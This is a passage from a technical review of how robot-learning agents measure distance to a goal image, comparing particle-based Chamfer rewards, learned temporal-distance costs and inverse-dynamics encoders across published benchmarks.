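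Once the particles are matched, the reward also depends only on their positions. A T-shaped block with a single particle at its centre would earn the full reward in the goal position at any angle, unless its appearance changed enough to prevent a match. Haramati and colleagues trained an agent to turn T-shaped blocks, and its policy inferred their orientation from the appearance vector. But for this reward to reflect orientation, it would need a different distance function or several particles spread over each block.

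### Filtering out the robot

The formula treats the arm's particles like any others, so Haramati and colleagues remove all particles that don't belong to objects of interest before they calculate the reward. This is meant to avoid the problem that ROLL's mask addresses.

A small neural network filters the particles by using each one's appearance vector to classify it as an object of interest or not. Haramati and colleagues labelled the particles in 20 images, which took five minutes, and trained the classifier in a few seconds. Only the reward uses the classifier, so the policy still receives the arm's particles and the trained agent doesn't need the classifier.

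Labelling takes only five minutes, but it supplies information the encoder lacks about which objects matter to the task. If the classifier wrongly discards a cube, the cube's position no longer affects the reward, and if it wrongly keeps part of the arm, the arm's pose affects the reward again. The ablations don't include a run without the filter, so they don't show how much the result depends on it.

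### Success with the Chamfer reward

Haramati and colleagues trained the same image-based agent with either the Chamfer reward or a reward based on the true average distance between the cubes and their goals. Since the encoder and policy network were the same, the gap between the two results shows how much success is lost by computing the reward from images. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which every cube ended up within about half a cube's width of its goal. The SMORL results are for Haramati and colleagues' version, which uses DLP as its encoder.

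| Agent and reward | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Their agent, true distance | 96.8 | 91.9 |
| Their agent, Chamfer reward | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| SMORL, image-based reward for one cube | 83.8 | 50.9 |

With the Chamfer reward, three-cube success fell by 34 points, and the cubes ended more than twice as far from their goals on average. Haramati and colleagues attribute this to noisy particles and to cubes hidden by the arm or other cubes. With more cubes, at least one is more likely to be hidden, and a hidden cube disturbs the reward for the whole scene. SMORL's reward depends on a single cube, which may be why it did better than the Chamfer agent with two cubes. Its lower score with three is less certain, because the Chamfer agent's results varied by about nine points across three training runs.

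They suggest using more cameras to compute the reward, which wouldn't burden the trained agent. They also warn that the gap may make their method harder to run directly on a real robot, where no simulator provides the true distance.

The paper's best-known results come from agents trained on the true distance, not the Chamfer reward. In its Adjacent-Goals task, three cubes have to end up next to each other, so placing one can easily disturb another. Haramati and colleagues' agent solved 96.3% of episodes when it received the true positions and 71.0% when it received images. SMORL, also trained on the true distance, solved 71.6% with the true positions. The image-based agent that learned with three cubes solved 72% of episodes with four and 40% with six.

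These figures are evidence about the policy network, a transformer that takes in all the current and goal particles and can relate one cube to another. They show that particles contain enough information to solve such tasks, but they don't test whether the distance between particles makes a good reward. The 58% and 76.5% figures are the relevant results for that question.

### More recent work with particles

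Later systems have mostly used particles without a distance reward. *EC-Diffuser* (2024) needs no reward because it learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. Given a goal image, it generates future particles and actions.

*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a particle encoder together with a world model on video. The model can also take a goal image and generate a sequence of particles that leads towards it. A small network, trained on recordings that include the robot's actions, then turns the changes in this sequence into commands. The robot carries these out, and the model generates a new sequence from the resulting image.

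The system solved 92.7% of episodes that involved pushing one cube, 74% with two and 62.1% with three. *EC-Diffuser* solved 94.8%, 91.7% and 89.4%, but it trained a separate policy for each number of cubes, whereas the newer system used one model for all three. On a set of tasks with drawers, buttons and other objects, the newer system solved 100% of episodes in one task and 89% in another, more than any baseline. In a third task it solved only 6%, while the best baseline solved 81%.

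None of these scores measures latent distance. Daniel and colleagues leave explicit reward modelling to future work. Their encoder would still need a step that matches particles between images, because each particle starts from a patch of the image and can move only within a region around it. A cube that crosses the table will therefore pass from one particle to another, so comparing particle 5 in one image with particle 5 in another would not follow the cube.

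*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to distance. Its agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and represents each image with DLP particles. The reward is 0 when the state equals the goal and −1 otherwise, so it does not use Chamfer distance. From this reward the agent learns a value function V(s, g), which estimates future reward and is higher when fewer steps separate state s from goal g.

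The system also uses the value function to choose intermediate goals. A second network proposes several future states g̃, and the system discards any for which V(s, g̃) is too low. It picks the remaining state with the highest V(g̃, g), pursues it for a fixed number of steps and then chooses again. If the current state is at least as close to the final goal as the chosen state, the agent heads directly for the final goal.

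This raised success on the hardest task by more than 150% compared with the same kind of agent without intermediate goals. It doesn't use hand-written rules to match particles, but the goal here is a complete state, so the robot arm's position counts towards reaching it.

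## Counting time steps instead of comparing features

Masks, slots and keypoints are all ways of choosing which features of two images to compare. Temporal distance is instead a network's estimate of the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The value function that Haramati, Qi and colleagues learned from recordings is one example. The order of frames in a recording provides the training signal, so nobody has to label objects or match them between images.

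### An embedding whose distance is travel time

Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, trained an encoder φ so that the distance between two encodings would match the smallest number of steps between the two images. They began with a Q-function and a very simple reward, which is 1 when the next image equals the goal image and 0 otherwise. The value of taking action a at image o_t is then

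Q(o_t, a, o_g) = 1 if o_{t+1} = o_g, and γ · max_{a′} Q(o_{t+1}, a′, o_g) otherwise

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value by γ, so if the agent still needs h steps after this action, Q = γ^h. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.73 when 3 steps remain and 0.12 when 20 remain.

Two camera images almost never match exactly, so the agent would almost never receive this reward. Florensa and colleagues got round the problem with goal relabelling, half of the time using an image from up to 32 steps later in the same run. They also built the exponential form into the network:

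Q(o_t, a, o_g) = γ^‖f(φ(o_t), a) − φ(o_g)‖

Here f predicts the encoding of the next image, so it acts as a small world model. Training on prediction alone would allow a useless solution in which φ and f always output 0. In this network, that solution would make every value 1, but training also requires the value to be γ^h for an image h steps further on.

The tests used a simulated ball on an open surface, a ball that had to go around a wall, and a Jaco robot arm that had to reach a pose. The exponential form learned faster and ended closer to the goal than ordinary Q-networks. In one successful run around the wall, the value followed γ^h as the ball approached the goal, while the pixel distance stayed about the same until the ball was nearly there.

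The ball had trouble reaching goals far along the other side of the wall. The arm kept swinging around its goal pose, perhaps because a single image doesn't show velocity. None of the tasks included an object for the agent to move, so they don't show how much such a distance would depend on the position of a robot compared with that of a puck.

### Why a step count discounts the arm

Suppose the arm can get from any pose to any other in 3 steps, and pushing the puck to its target takes 20. The goal image shows both the arm and the puck in their target positions. The table uses the two-number latent (arm, puck) from the earlier toy example.

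| State | Arm off by | Puck off by | Squared Euclidean distance | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 3 + 20 + 3 = 26 |
| Arm aligned, puck untouched | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 + 20 + 3 = 26 |
| Arm beside the puck, puck untouched | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 20 + 3 = 23 |
| Puck home, arm elsewhere | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Both in place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As before, Euclidean distance ranks aligning the arm above bringing the puck home, and here it even ranks bringing the puck home slightly below doing nothing. The step count reverses the order of the first two, with 3 steps left to the goal after bringing the puck home and 26 after aligning the arm. Aligning the arm first gains nothing, because the arm has to leave that pose to fetch the puck.

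In the third row, moving the arm to the puck reduces the count from 26 to 23, a further advantage over ROLL's object-only reward, which doesn't change until contact.

### LEXA's two distances

Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues made this argument for tasks with objects in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) and tested it in an agent called LEXA. LEXA learns a world model from images and trains two policies inside it. The explorer seeks out states where several copies of a prediction network give different predictions, and the achiever practises reaching the states shown in stored images.

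Mendonca and colleagues trained the achiever with either of two rewards. The cosine reward scales the latent state s and the goal's latent state g to length 1 and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate:

r = Σ_i s̄_i ḡ_i

It reaches its maximum of 1 when both vectors point in the same direction, so it compares everything in the latent at once. The temporal reward needs a network d of its own:

1. The achiever acts inside the world model for H steps, which produces an imagined trajectory.
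2. Training picks two moments k steps apart in that trajectory. The network d receives their predicted image encodings, ê_t and ê_{t+k}, and learns to output k/H.
3. In a tenth of the pairs, the two images come from different trajectories. The target for these is the maximum distance.
4. The reward is −d(ê_t, e_g), where e_g is the encoding of the goal image.

Without step 3, d would train only on pairs at most H steps apart and could output arbitrary values for distant goals. LEXA learned more slowly when Mendonca and colleagues left this step out.

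The table gives the percentage of test goals each version reached, averaged over the goals in each setting and three random seeds. The simulator supplied the positions of the objects and joints.

| Setting | Cosine | Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (kettle, light switch, cabinets and so on) | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Poses of a two-legged walker | 73.1 | 36.7 |

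Temporal distance did better in both settings with objects. With the bins, most of the gap came from tasks that involved both blocks. The gap was wider in the kitchen, where there are more objects and they are harder to see. Temporal distance helped there with small items such as the light switch.

In the pose tasks, agents using cosine distance reached about twice as many goals as those using temporal distance. Only the robot matters in those images, so a measure that gives little weight to its pose is poorly suited to the task. Mendonca and colleagues also point out that temporal distance has to be learned from scratch.

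Dynamical Distance Learning, an earlier method with a learned temporal distance, solved none of the kitchen tasks and 35% of the bin tasks. Mendonca and colleagues attribute this to its poor exploration. A step count can guide an agent towards a moved kettle only if the training data include moving kettles.

### Making the latent distance a value function

LEXA trains a policy, but the same idea can serve a planner that searches for actions in a world model. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, trained the encoder E itself so that the ordinary Euclidean distance would measure travel time. They define the value of state s for goal g as

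V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

and fit it to a cost of 1 for every step the agent spends away from the goal. For one recorded step away from the goal, the error is

x = −1 + γ V(s_{t+1}, g) − V(s_t, g)

In implicit Q-learning, the loss is τ · x² when x is positive and (1 − τ) · x² when it is negative, with τ close to 1. A positive x means that the next state was better than the current estimate implied. With τ = 0.9, positive errors count nine times as much as negative ones, so the value shifts towards the fastest routes in the data even if most recordings follow slower ones.

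Destrade and colleagues trained on random movements of a single point, in a square with a wall and a door and in small mazes. In both settings, the walls' positions changed between episodes. The table gives the percentage of start and goal pairs that the planner solved, out of 200 pairs for the wall and 80 for the maze.

| What the encoder trains on | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
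|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next encoding | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Value, same distance both ways | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value, distance may differ by direction | 71 | 96 | 63 |

The symmetric version improved on the plain Euclidean cost in the wall task but not in the maze. The directional version did best everywhere, even where travel takes equally long both ways. Destrade and colleagues attribute this to a more expressive network. Training the encoder on prediction and value together gave worse results than training it on value alone.

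They expect the distance to be least accurate for distant goals, partly because discounting flattens the value there. With γ = 0.98, the value of a state h steps from the goal is −(1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ). One extra step changes it by 0.94 when the goal is 3 steps away but by only 0.13 when it is 100 steps away. Noise in the encoding can easily hide a difference that small.

### A directed cost from recorded trajectories

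Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, kept LeWM's encoder and predictor and trained a separate cost alongside them, using recorded demonstrations without rewards:

d(z_s → z_g) = ‖φ(z_s) − φ(z_g)‖ + max_k max(0, ψ_k(z_s) − ψ_k(z_g))

Both φ and ψ are learned functions of the encoding. The norm is the same in both directions, but the other term can differ. Suppose one ψ is 5 when the puck lies on the floor and 0 when it lies on the table. That term then adds 5 to the distance for getting the puck from the floor to the table and nothing for knocking it off.

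For two frames i < j of the same recording, training pushes the cost d(z_i → z_j) toward j − i, the number of time steps between them. For frames from different recordings, the loss penalizes any cost below a set margin. Training also makes the predictor more accurate over five steps, the length of the planner's search.

Bai and Xiong compared this system with LeWM on goals 25 steps ahead, with 50 episodes per task and ten random seeds. The table separates the effect of the new training from that of planning with the new cost.

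| Task | LeWM, Euclidean cost | New encoder, Euclidean cost | New encoder, temporal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Push-T | 83.6 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) | 68.0 | 82.2 | 77.0 |

The temporal cost did slightly better in the two tasks without a movable object, although the Reacher differences are within the variation between seeds. It did worse than the Euclidean cost on the same encoder in both tasks with an object. Bai and Xiong therefore use the temporal cost for Two-Room and Reacher and the Euclidean cost for the other two in their main results, and they justify this choice by the kind of task.

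On Push-T, the temporal cost had a higher rank correlation with the number of steps between two frames than Euclidean distance did (0.91 against 0.79), but its success rate was 17 points lower. Nearly all its failures came after the pusher had touched the block. There were about 14 such failures in 50 episodes, compared with 6 for the Euclidean cost.

Bai and Xiong attribute this to the fine control of position and angle that the task requires. A slightly crooked block may be only a step or two from its goal, so a step count barely separates a near miss from a success. Using the temporal cost at a distance and the Euclidean cost near contact gave 77.6%, still below the Euclidean cost alone.

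### Near goals and far goals

*Time-to-Goal* reports large gains from a temporal cost, including on Push-T. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, froze a trained LeWM and fitted a small network on top, so that only the planning cost changed. Training takes a starting frame z_t and two later frames from the same recording, one nearer and one farther in time. The loss is

max(0, m + d(z_t, z_near) − d(z_t, z_far))

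The loss is zero once the learned distance to the farther frame exceeds that to the nearer one by at least m. The network learns only the order of the frames, and its output doesn't have to equal a number of steps.

| Task | Euclidean cost | Temporal cost, last predicted steps | Temporal cost, all predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a four-legged robot | 18.0 | 58.7 | 48.3 |
| Four rooms with distractors | 40.7 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
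| Push-T | 40.0 | 51.3 | 42.0 |
| Cube | 32.0 | 63.3 | 4.0 |

Average success across the tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0% when the cost covered only the end of the predicted sequence. Scoring every step severely hurt performance on Cube. Yu and Ye explain that the arm has to approach and grasp the cube while the goal is still many steps away, so a cost on every step favours plans that look better early but never complete the grasp.

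Yu and Ye's results on Push-T probably conflict with Bai and Xiong's because Yu and Ye's goals were three times as far away, at 75 steps. You et al. had found Euclidean distance reliable only close to the goal, and their own remedy shows the same pattern.

You et al. built a graph that connects each encoded training image to its nearest neighbours, and used the shortest path length through it as the planning cost. This needs no time labels. On Push-T, the graph and Euclidean costs both solved 91% of goals 25 steps away, but the graph cost solved 63% at 50 steps and 28% at 100, compared with 43% and 13% for the Euclidean cost.

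Goal distance doesn't explain the disagreement on Cube, because Yu and Ye's goals there were only 20 steps away. When they introduced the temporal cost, they also shortened the planner's first search from four predicted steps to two, so the 31-point gain may not come from the cost alone.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh trained a network to predict how many frames separate two recorded images of Two-Room, then used that prediction as the cost for a world model. With the world model frozen, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%.

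A cost that decoded the dot's position and measured straight-line distance reached 88%, although it predicted spatial distance more accurately. The temporal cost averaged 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in the same room, a difference that straight-line distance does not capture.

### How the recordings shape the distance

A learned step count reflects how many steps some policy took, which may be many more than necessary. If a demonstrator took 40 steps to complete a push that needs 20, the label in Bai and Xiong's data would be 40. Destrade and colleagues similarly warn that in poor recordings, neighbouring states can appear far apart.

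*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* trains its cost on the order of images in successful runs, where a later image should be closer to the goal. Because runs can loop or take detours, the method cuts out loops and compares only consecutive images. It solved 98% of episodes in a two-room task, up from 54%, and 96% in a maze, up from 82%. Most of the successful runs it trained on went straight to the goal, so there were few loops or detours to correct.

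LEXA's distance estimates improve as the achiever does, because the distance network always trains on the achiever's latest imagined runs. But if the achiever can't yet push a puck, only the arm moves in those runs. The network could then predict the number of steps k from the arm alone, and the reward would again track the arm's pose, which is the problem that counting time steps was meant to fix. LEXA relies on its explorer to supply other experience.

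### Pairs the network has never seen

The planner compares the goal with predicted encodings, while a temporal network often trains on encodings of real images. Singh measured the effect of this mismatch on two trained versions of LeWM. With an accurate predictor, the network's error was 3% higher on predicted encodings than on real ones. With LeWM's official weights, which had a less accurate predictor, it was 74% higher.

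Training on both kinds of encoding reduced that gap to 11%. With those weights, the temporal cost still solved 34% of distant goals, compared with 70% for the decoded-position cost. Singh concludes that the simpler cost is safer when the predictor is poor, though the evidence comes from one environment and one training seed per model.

Pairs from different recordings can also be mislabeled. LEXA gives them the maximum distance, and Bai and Xiong push their cost above a margin, but two recordings can pass through the same place. The agent then learns that a reachable goal is far away.

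The curriculum method deals with distant pairs by starting the agent near each goal, where the original Euclidean cost still works. It trains on those runs and then moves the starting positions outwards. It needs a signal that the agent has reached the goal and a way to place the agent at chosen starting points, which is easy in a simulator.

### Changes that can't be undone

An arm that can push but not grasp may slide a block against a wall in 5 steps and then be unable to move it back. A symmetric distance must give both directions the same value. Florensa and colleagues' embedding, You and colleagues' graph, and Yu and Ye's cost all have this limitation.

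Yu and Ye's training also depends on symmetry, because the loss compares one starting frame with two later ones, while the planner compares two predicted states with one goal. The learned order carries over to planning only if going back takes about as long as going forward.

A directed distance can represent the difference, but the model has to learn it from the recordings. No recording shows the block coming away from the wall, so no training pair has a label for that move. Only the margin on pairs from different recordings could make its distance large, and Bai and Xiong tie that margin to the length of their training windows, eight frames. The model could therefore assign an impossible move no greater distance than a slow one. A planner that minimizes this distance may then choose a path through a state from which the goal can't be reached.

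### Slow objects and clocks

Temporal distance gives more weight to whatever takes longer to change, whether or not the person who set the goal cares about it. Suppose the goal image shows the puck at its target and a cup that happened to be on a shelf, and someone has since moved the cup. Putting the cup back takes 30 steps, and pushing the puck to its target takes 4.

| Outcome | Steps left | What the person wanted |
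|---|---|---|
| Puck home, cup still out of place | 30 | Done |
| Cup back on the shelf, puck untouched | 4 | Not done |

The step count strongly favours the wrong outcome. The puck takes few steps to move, as the arm did in the earlier table, so leaving it in the wrong place adds little to the count. LEXA's kitchen tests can't reveal this error because success there required every object to be in the right place, including those the agent should have left alone.

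Things the agent can't control are another risk. If a clock is visible, its hands show almost exactly how many steps separate two frames of a recording, so a network trained to predict that number could learn to read the clock and ignore the puck. Lengthening shadows would have a similar effect. Yu and Ye's four-room task includes distractors, but they report no version without them, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Inverse dynamics trains an encoder to predict the action taken between two images, and the clock is much less useful for that.

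## Encoders trained to keep what actions change

Recordings contain two more signals that can steer an encoder toward relevant content without masks, slots or keypoints. The last image of a recording can serve as a goal, so a model can learn to predict only what still differs from it. The recording also includes the robot's actions, so an encoder can learn to keep the information needed to identify which action the robot took.

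### Predicting the difference from the goal

Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, start from a complaint about world models that predict whole images. For a robot picking up a pen from a cluttered desk, the usual training objective gives the pen no more weight than anything else on the desk. (Suraj Nair, the lead author, is not the Nair who led the work on RIG.)

They support this with a short proof about planners that pick the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. If c_i is the true cost of sequence i and c_1 that of the best sequence, the planner's choice is within ε of the best when the model's error is less than ε on the best sequence and less than (c_i − c_1) − ε on every sequence more than ε worse. If c_1 is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the model can be wrong by up to 0.7 about a sequence that costs 1.0, but only by 0.05 about one that costs 0.35. Accuracy therefore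 matters most for sequences that nearly succeed.

Their method, GAP, tries to put the accuracy there:

1. A random policy records 2,000 episodes of 50 steps. Training cuts out 30-step clips and treats the last frame of each as the goal image s_g, a form of goal relabelling.
2. The encoder receives the current image s_t and the goal image together and outputs one vector, z_t.
3. A small network predicts the next vector from z_t and the action.
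4. A decoder turns each vector into the difference image s_g − s_t.

Written as a squared error, the loss over H predicted steps is

L = Σ_{h=0}^{H} ‖dec(ẑ_{t+h}) − (s_g − s_{t+h})‖²

where ẑ_t is the encoder's own vector and the later ones are predictions. The table and any block that is already in place cancel in the subtraction, so the vector doesn't have to describe them. For planning, GAP pairs the goal image with itself to get z_g, the encoding of "no difference", and looks for actions that minimise Σ_h ‖ẑ_{t+h} − z_g‖².

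The subtraction cancels the arm only if the arm is already in its goal pose. Otherwise the difference image shows the arm twice, in its current pose and its goal pose. With a random policy, many clips presumably show the arm moving while the blocks stay still, so GAP removes the background from the latent distance more reliably than it removes the arm.

The tests used a simulated Sawyer arm and goals the model hadn't trained on. The arm had to push one of three blocks, push two blocks, close a door or open it. Across 200 trials per task, GAP succeeded more often than a world model that reconstructs whole images, a world model whose encoder learned by predicting actions, and RIG. The gain was 10 to 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Nair, Savarese and Finn also compared predictions with the simulator for 1,000 random action sequences. GAP had the highest average error across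 all of them but by far the lowest on the best ten, where, according to the proof, low error matters most. On the door tasks, a version that predicted the difference from the starting image instead of from the goal did about as well as GAP.

GAP depends on scenes where little moves except the robot and what it touches. Nair, Savarese and Finn expect it to do worse with changing light or moving distractors, because these also make the current image differ from the goal. They think a person would then have to indicate which changes matter.

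### Recovering the action from two encodings

Inverse dynamics handles moving distractors better. A small network h receives the encodings before and after an action and guesses the action, and its error trains the encoder as well:

L_inv = ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

Encoding the hands of a clock doesn't reduce this loss, but encoding the arm's position does.

L_inv also prevents collapse, a failure in world models without a decoder where the encoder outputs the same vector for every image. These models train a predictor g to predict the next encoding, with a loss of ‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖², and a constant encoding brings this loss to 0. Suppose the robot moves one unit left or right with equal probability. If the encoding is constant, the best guess for the action is always 0 and L_inv is 1. L_inv can reach 0 only if the encodings show which way the robot moved.

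Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, used inverse dynamics as their only protection against collapse. In their simplest test, each action moved a dot in an image by a chosen amount. The encoding had 64 numbers, but nearly all its variation lay along two directions, and a grid of dot positions became a nearly square grid of encodings. The latent distance between two images therefore roughly matched the distance between the dots. Adding another dot that the agent could control separately added two directions, while adding one that moved at random added none. On simple 2D and 3D control tasks, planning with these encodings was competitive with planning in LeWM-style models.

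Ivashkov and colleagues suggest that the grid came out so regular because the easiest way to make an action recoverable is to give it a fixed shift in the encoding, z_{t+1} − z_t ≈ ρ(a_t). This suits a world where the action moves only the dot. A robot's action moves the arm at every step but the puck only during contact, so such a shift would mostly describe the arm.

### SLIM

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, tested inverse dynamics on a world model that had stopped working. They built SLIM, a simulated table seen from above, with several small objects and two coloured zones. A round pusher has 20 planning steps to reach the state in the goal image. There are four levels:

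- Navigation only requires the pusher to reach a zone.
- In the medium level, the pusher, the object and the zone lie on a straight line.
- In the hard level, they are about 25 pixels out of line, so the pusher has to steer the object.
- In the very hard level, they are far apart along a diagonal.

Distances are in pixels. The frame is 512 pixels wide, and the objects and the pusher have a radius of about 15 pixels. A push counts as a success if the object ends within 40 pixels of its zone.

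The world model was LeWM, which adds a term to the prediction loss that pushes its encodings toward a Gaussian distribution to prevent collapse. LeWM solved 98% of Push-T episodes but only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. Its encoder had lost the positions of both the pusher and the objects. When Strohm and colleagues trained a network to read the pusher's position from the encoding, it was off by 163 pixels, about the same as always guessing the average position (165 pixels), and the error for the objects was 168 pixels. The predicted encodings hardly depended on the action, so every action sequence had nearly the same planning cost.

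Strohm and colleagues trace this to how little of the picture the robot's actions change. Under identical random actions, 0.37% of the picture changes per planning step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. In 25 steps, these actions move Push-T's large block by 27 pixels and a SLIM object by about 1 pixel. The next encoding is easy to predict even if the encoder leaves out everything that moves. The Gaussian term keeps the encodings of different images apart, but the differences need not concern the pusher or the objects. Setting the term's weight to a third or three times the usual value didn't help.

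The remedy was to add two inverse-dynamics terms to LeWM's loss, both using the same network h:

‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖² + ‖h(z_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

The encoder term, on the left, uses the encodings of two real images and trains the encoder. The predictor term, on the right, replaces the later encoding with the predicted one, ẑ_{t+1}, and trains only the predictor and h. Planning doesn't use h. The table gives the percentage of trials solved, over three training runs for the learned models.

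| Method | Navigation | Medium | Hard | Very hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| LeWM with both terms | 99.0 | 24.3 | 15.7 | 0 | 34.8 |
| Moving in one fixed direction | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Scripted controller with true positions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 82 |

The fixed-direction policy ignores the goal, and Strohm and colleagues picked its direction and duration for each level after seeing the results. It solves 20% of medium trials, so the repaired model's 24.3% is weak evidence that the model pushes toward the goal. The repaired model's 15.7% on the hard level is better evidence, because the fixed-direction policy solves none of those trials, but the scripted controller solves 100%.

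### Controls

Strohm and colleagues tested which part of the remedy was responsible for its effect. These figures come from one training run per version, and the run used for the full method was the best of three.

| Version | Trials solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No inverse dynamics | 0 |
| Predictor term only | 1.0 |
| Encoder term only | 29.0 |
| Both terms, actions shuffled among examples | 0.3 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | 4.8 |
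| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, both terms | 16.3 |
| Both terms | 36.8 |

Shuffling the actions keeps the extra network and computation but pairs each transition with the wrong action, so its failure shows that the gain comes from information about actions. The encoder term accounts for most of the gain, and the predictor term helps only alongside it. With DINOv2 frozen, the loss could change only a thin layer that compresses DINOv2's output. The loss still more than tripled success, but to less than half that of the encoder trained from scratch.

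Another experiment varied the scene. The table shows how much of the picture changes per step under random actions, and the percentage of trials solved.

| Scene | Picture changed (%) | LeWM | LeWM with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | 0.5 | 32.3 |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36 | 0 | 33.5 |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster pusher | 1.10 | 10.0 | 55.8 |
| Lighter objects, even larger fast pusher | 1.65 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

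Larger objects didn't help because the pusher still rarely hit them. LeWM recovered when more of the picture responded to the robot's actions. But the share of the picture that responds can't fully explain the difference between benchmarks. LeWM plans well on Push-T, where the share is 0.57%, yet it solved only 10% of SLIM trials when the share was 1.10%. Strohm and colleagues limit their claim to scenes within SLIM.

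The repair also failed in some other settings. With a larger encoder and the same amount of training, the full method solved only 3.3% of trials. When Strohm and colleagues added walls to the table, one of five training runs failed to converge. On a task with a robot arm and a single cube, the loss made no difference, with 3 of 50 episodes solved compared with 4 without it.

### Why the pusher comes back before the objects

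On SLIM, an action sets the pusher's velocity. The pusher's movement between two images is nearly always enough to recover the action, so an encoding that contains only the pusher, and none of the objects, can make L_inv very small.

The repaired encoding gave the pusher's position to within 8.5 pixels, and it still recovered the objects' positions to within 15.1, about the radius of an object. Strohm and colleagues call this an empirical finding, because the action doesn't determine where the objects are. Contact may be part of the reason, though they didn't test this. When the pusher runs into an object, it moves less than its action would normally move it, so the object's position helps to explain the movement.

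A weak loss is enough for the encoder to represent the pusher again, but pushing needs a strong one. With both loss terms weighted at 0.1, the model solved 41% of navigation trials and 1% of hard ones. At 0.3 it solved all the navigation trials and 7% of the hard ones, and at the full weight of 1 it solved 17% of the hard ones.

The latent distance followed the same pattern. For 30 navigation scenes, Strohm and colleagues scored 64 action sequences with the planning cost and then ran them in the simulator. The rank correlation between the planning cost and the simulator results was 0.84. On the medium level it was 0.12, though this is a harsh test because most of the sequences barely moved the object, which left little to rank.

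The goal image for a push shows the pusher directly behind the object in its zone. If the latent distance mostly reflects the pusher, the planner can reduce this distance by driving the pusher straight there without the object. None of the tests separates the pusher's share of the distance from the object's, but one result fits this explanation. Strohm and colleagues replaced the single goal image with three in turn, showing the pusher behind the object, the object halfway to the zone, and the finished push. Success rose from 27% to 62% on the medium level and from 16% to 55% on the hard level. The pusher may have moved the object just by following the pictures, as the arm did in Sakib and colleagues' test with demonstration frames. Strohm and colleagues instead suggest that prediction errors build up over long plans and a nearby target is easier to reach, and the experiment doesn't show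 which explanation is right.

### What a single step can miss

Inverse dynamics can also lose things the robot does control. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, set up the model in which later work studies this. It splits the state of the world into a part s that the actions change and a part ξ that changes on its own:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

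For an agent walking beside a pond, s is its position on the path, and ξ includes the ducks and the sunlight. The ideal encoder outputs s and drops ξ. Efroni and colleagues showed that an encoder trained on single actions can drop ξ but may also give different values of s the same code.

Suppose an arm has six positions in a row, and each action moves it one place left or right unless it is already at that end. An encoder labels the positions red, green, blue, red, green, blue. A change from red to green always means a move to the right, and a change from red to blue always means a move to the left. At the ends, red to red means the arm tried to go left, and blue to blue means it tried to go right. The labels before and after each action determine which action it was, so L_inv is 0. But positions 1 and 4 have the same label, so the latent distance between them is 0.

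In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on data from a real robot arm that moved among nine positions. The encoder trained on single steps wrongly merged three of them (centre-left, centre and centre-right), as their theory had predicted. An autoencoder instead merged positions that looked alike.

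Their method, AC-State, predicts the first action from two images that lie k steps apart:

L = −log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)

Here f is the encoder, and k varies at random from 1 to a maximum K. In the row of six, an arm that starts at position 2 can be at position 1 two steps later only if it first went left, and at position 4 only if it first went right. An encoder that gives positions 1 and 4 the same label can't tell these cases apart, so its loss is higher. AC-State also limits how much the code can hold, because otherwise the encoder could copy the whole image and still predict the actions. On the robot arm, AC-State recovered all nine positions.

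Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in the guarantee for AC-State. Lamb and colleagues had assumed that K, the number of steps the network looks ahead, need be no larger than D, the greatest number of steps between any two states. Levine and colleagues gave a four-state example where D is 3 but K must be 4. They proved that K = 2D² + D is enough unless the system is periodic. In a periodic system, some pairs of states can't be reached from the same starting state in the same number of steps, so the encoder may merge them however large K is.

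They fixed this by also training a network to predict the next code from the current code and the action. In the row of six, that loss alone exposes the merged label, because going left leads to red from position 1 and to blue from position 4.

Both SLIM's repaired model and Ivashkov and colleagues' model include such a prediction loss, but they predict only single actions, and none of the proofs covers them. Lamb and colleagues assume a finite number of states, which excludes continuous control. They say this assumption also makes it infeasible to handle several objects with a robot. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the theory doesn't cover a block stuck against a wall.

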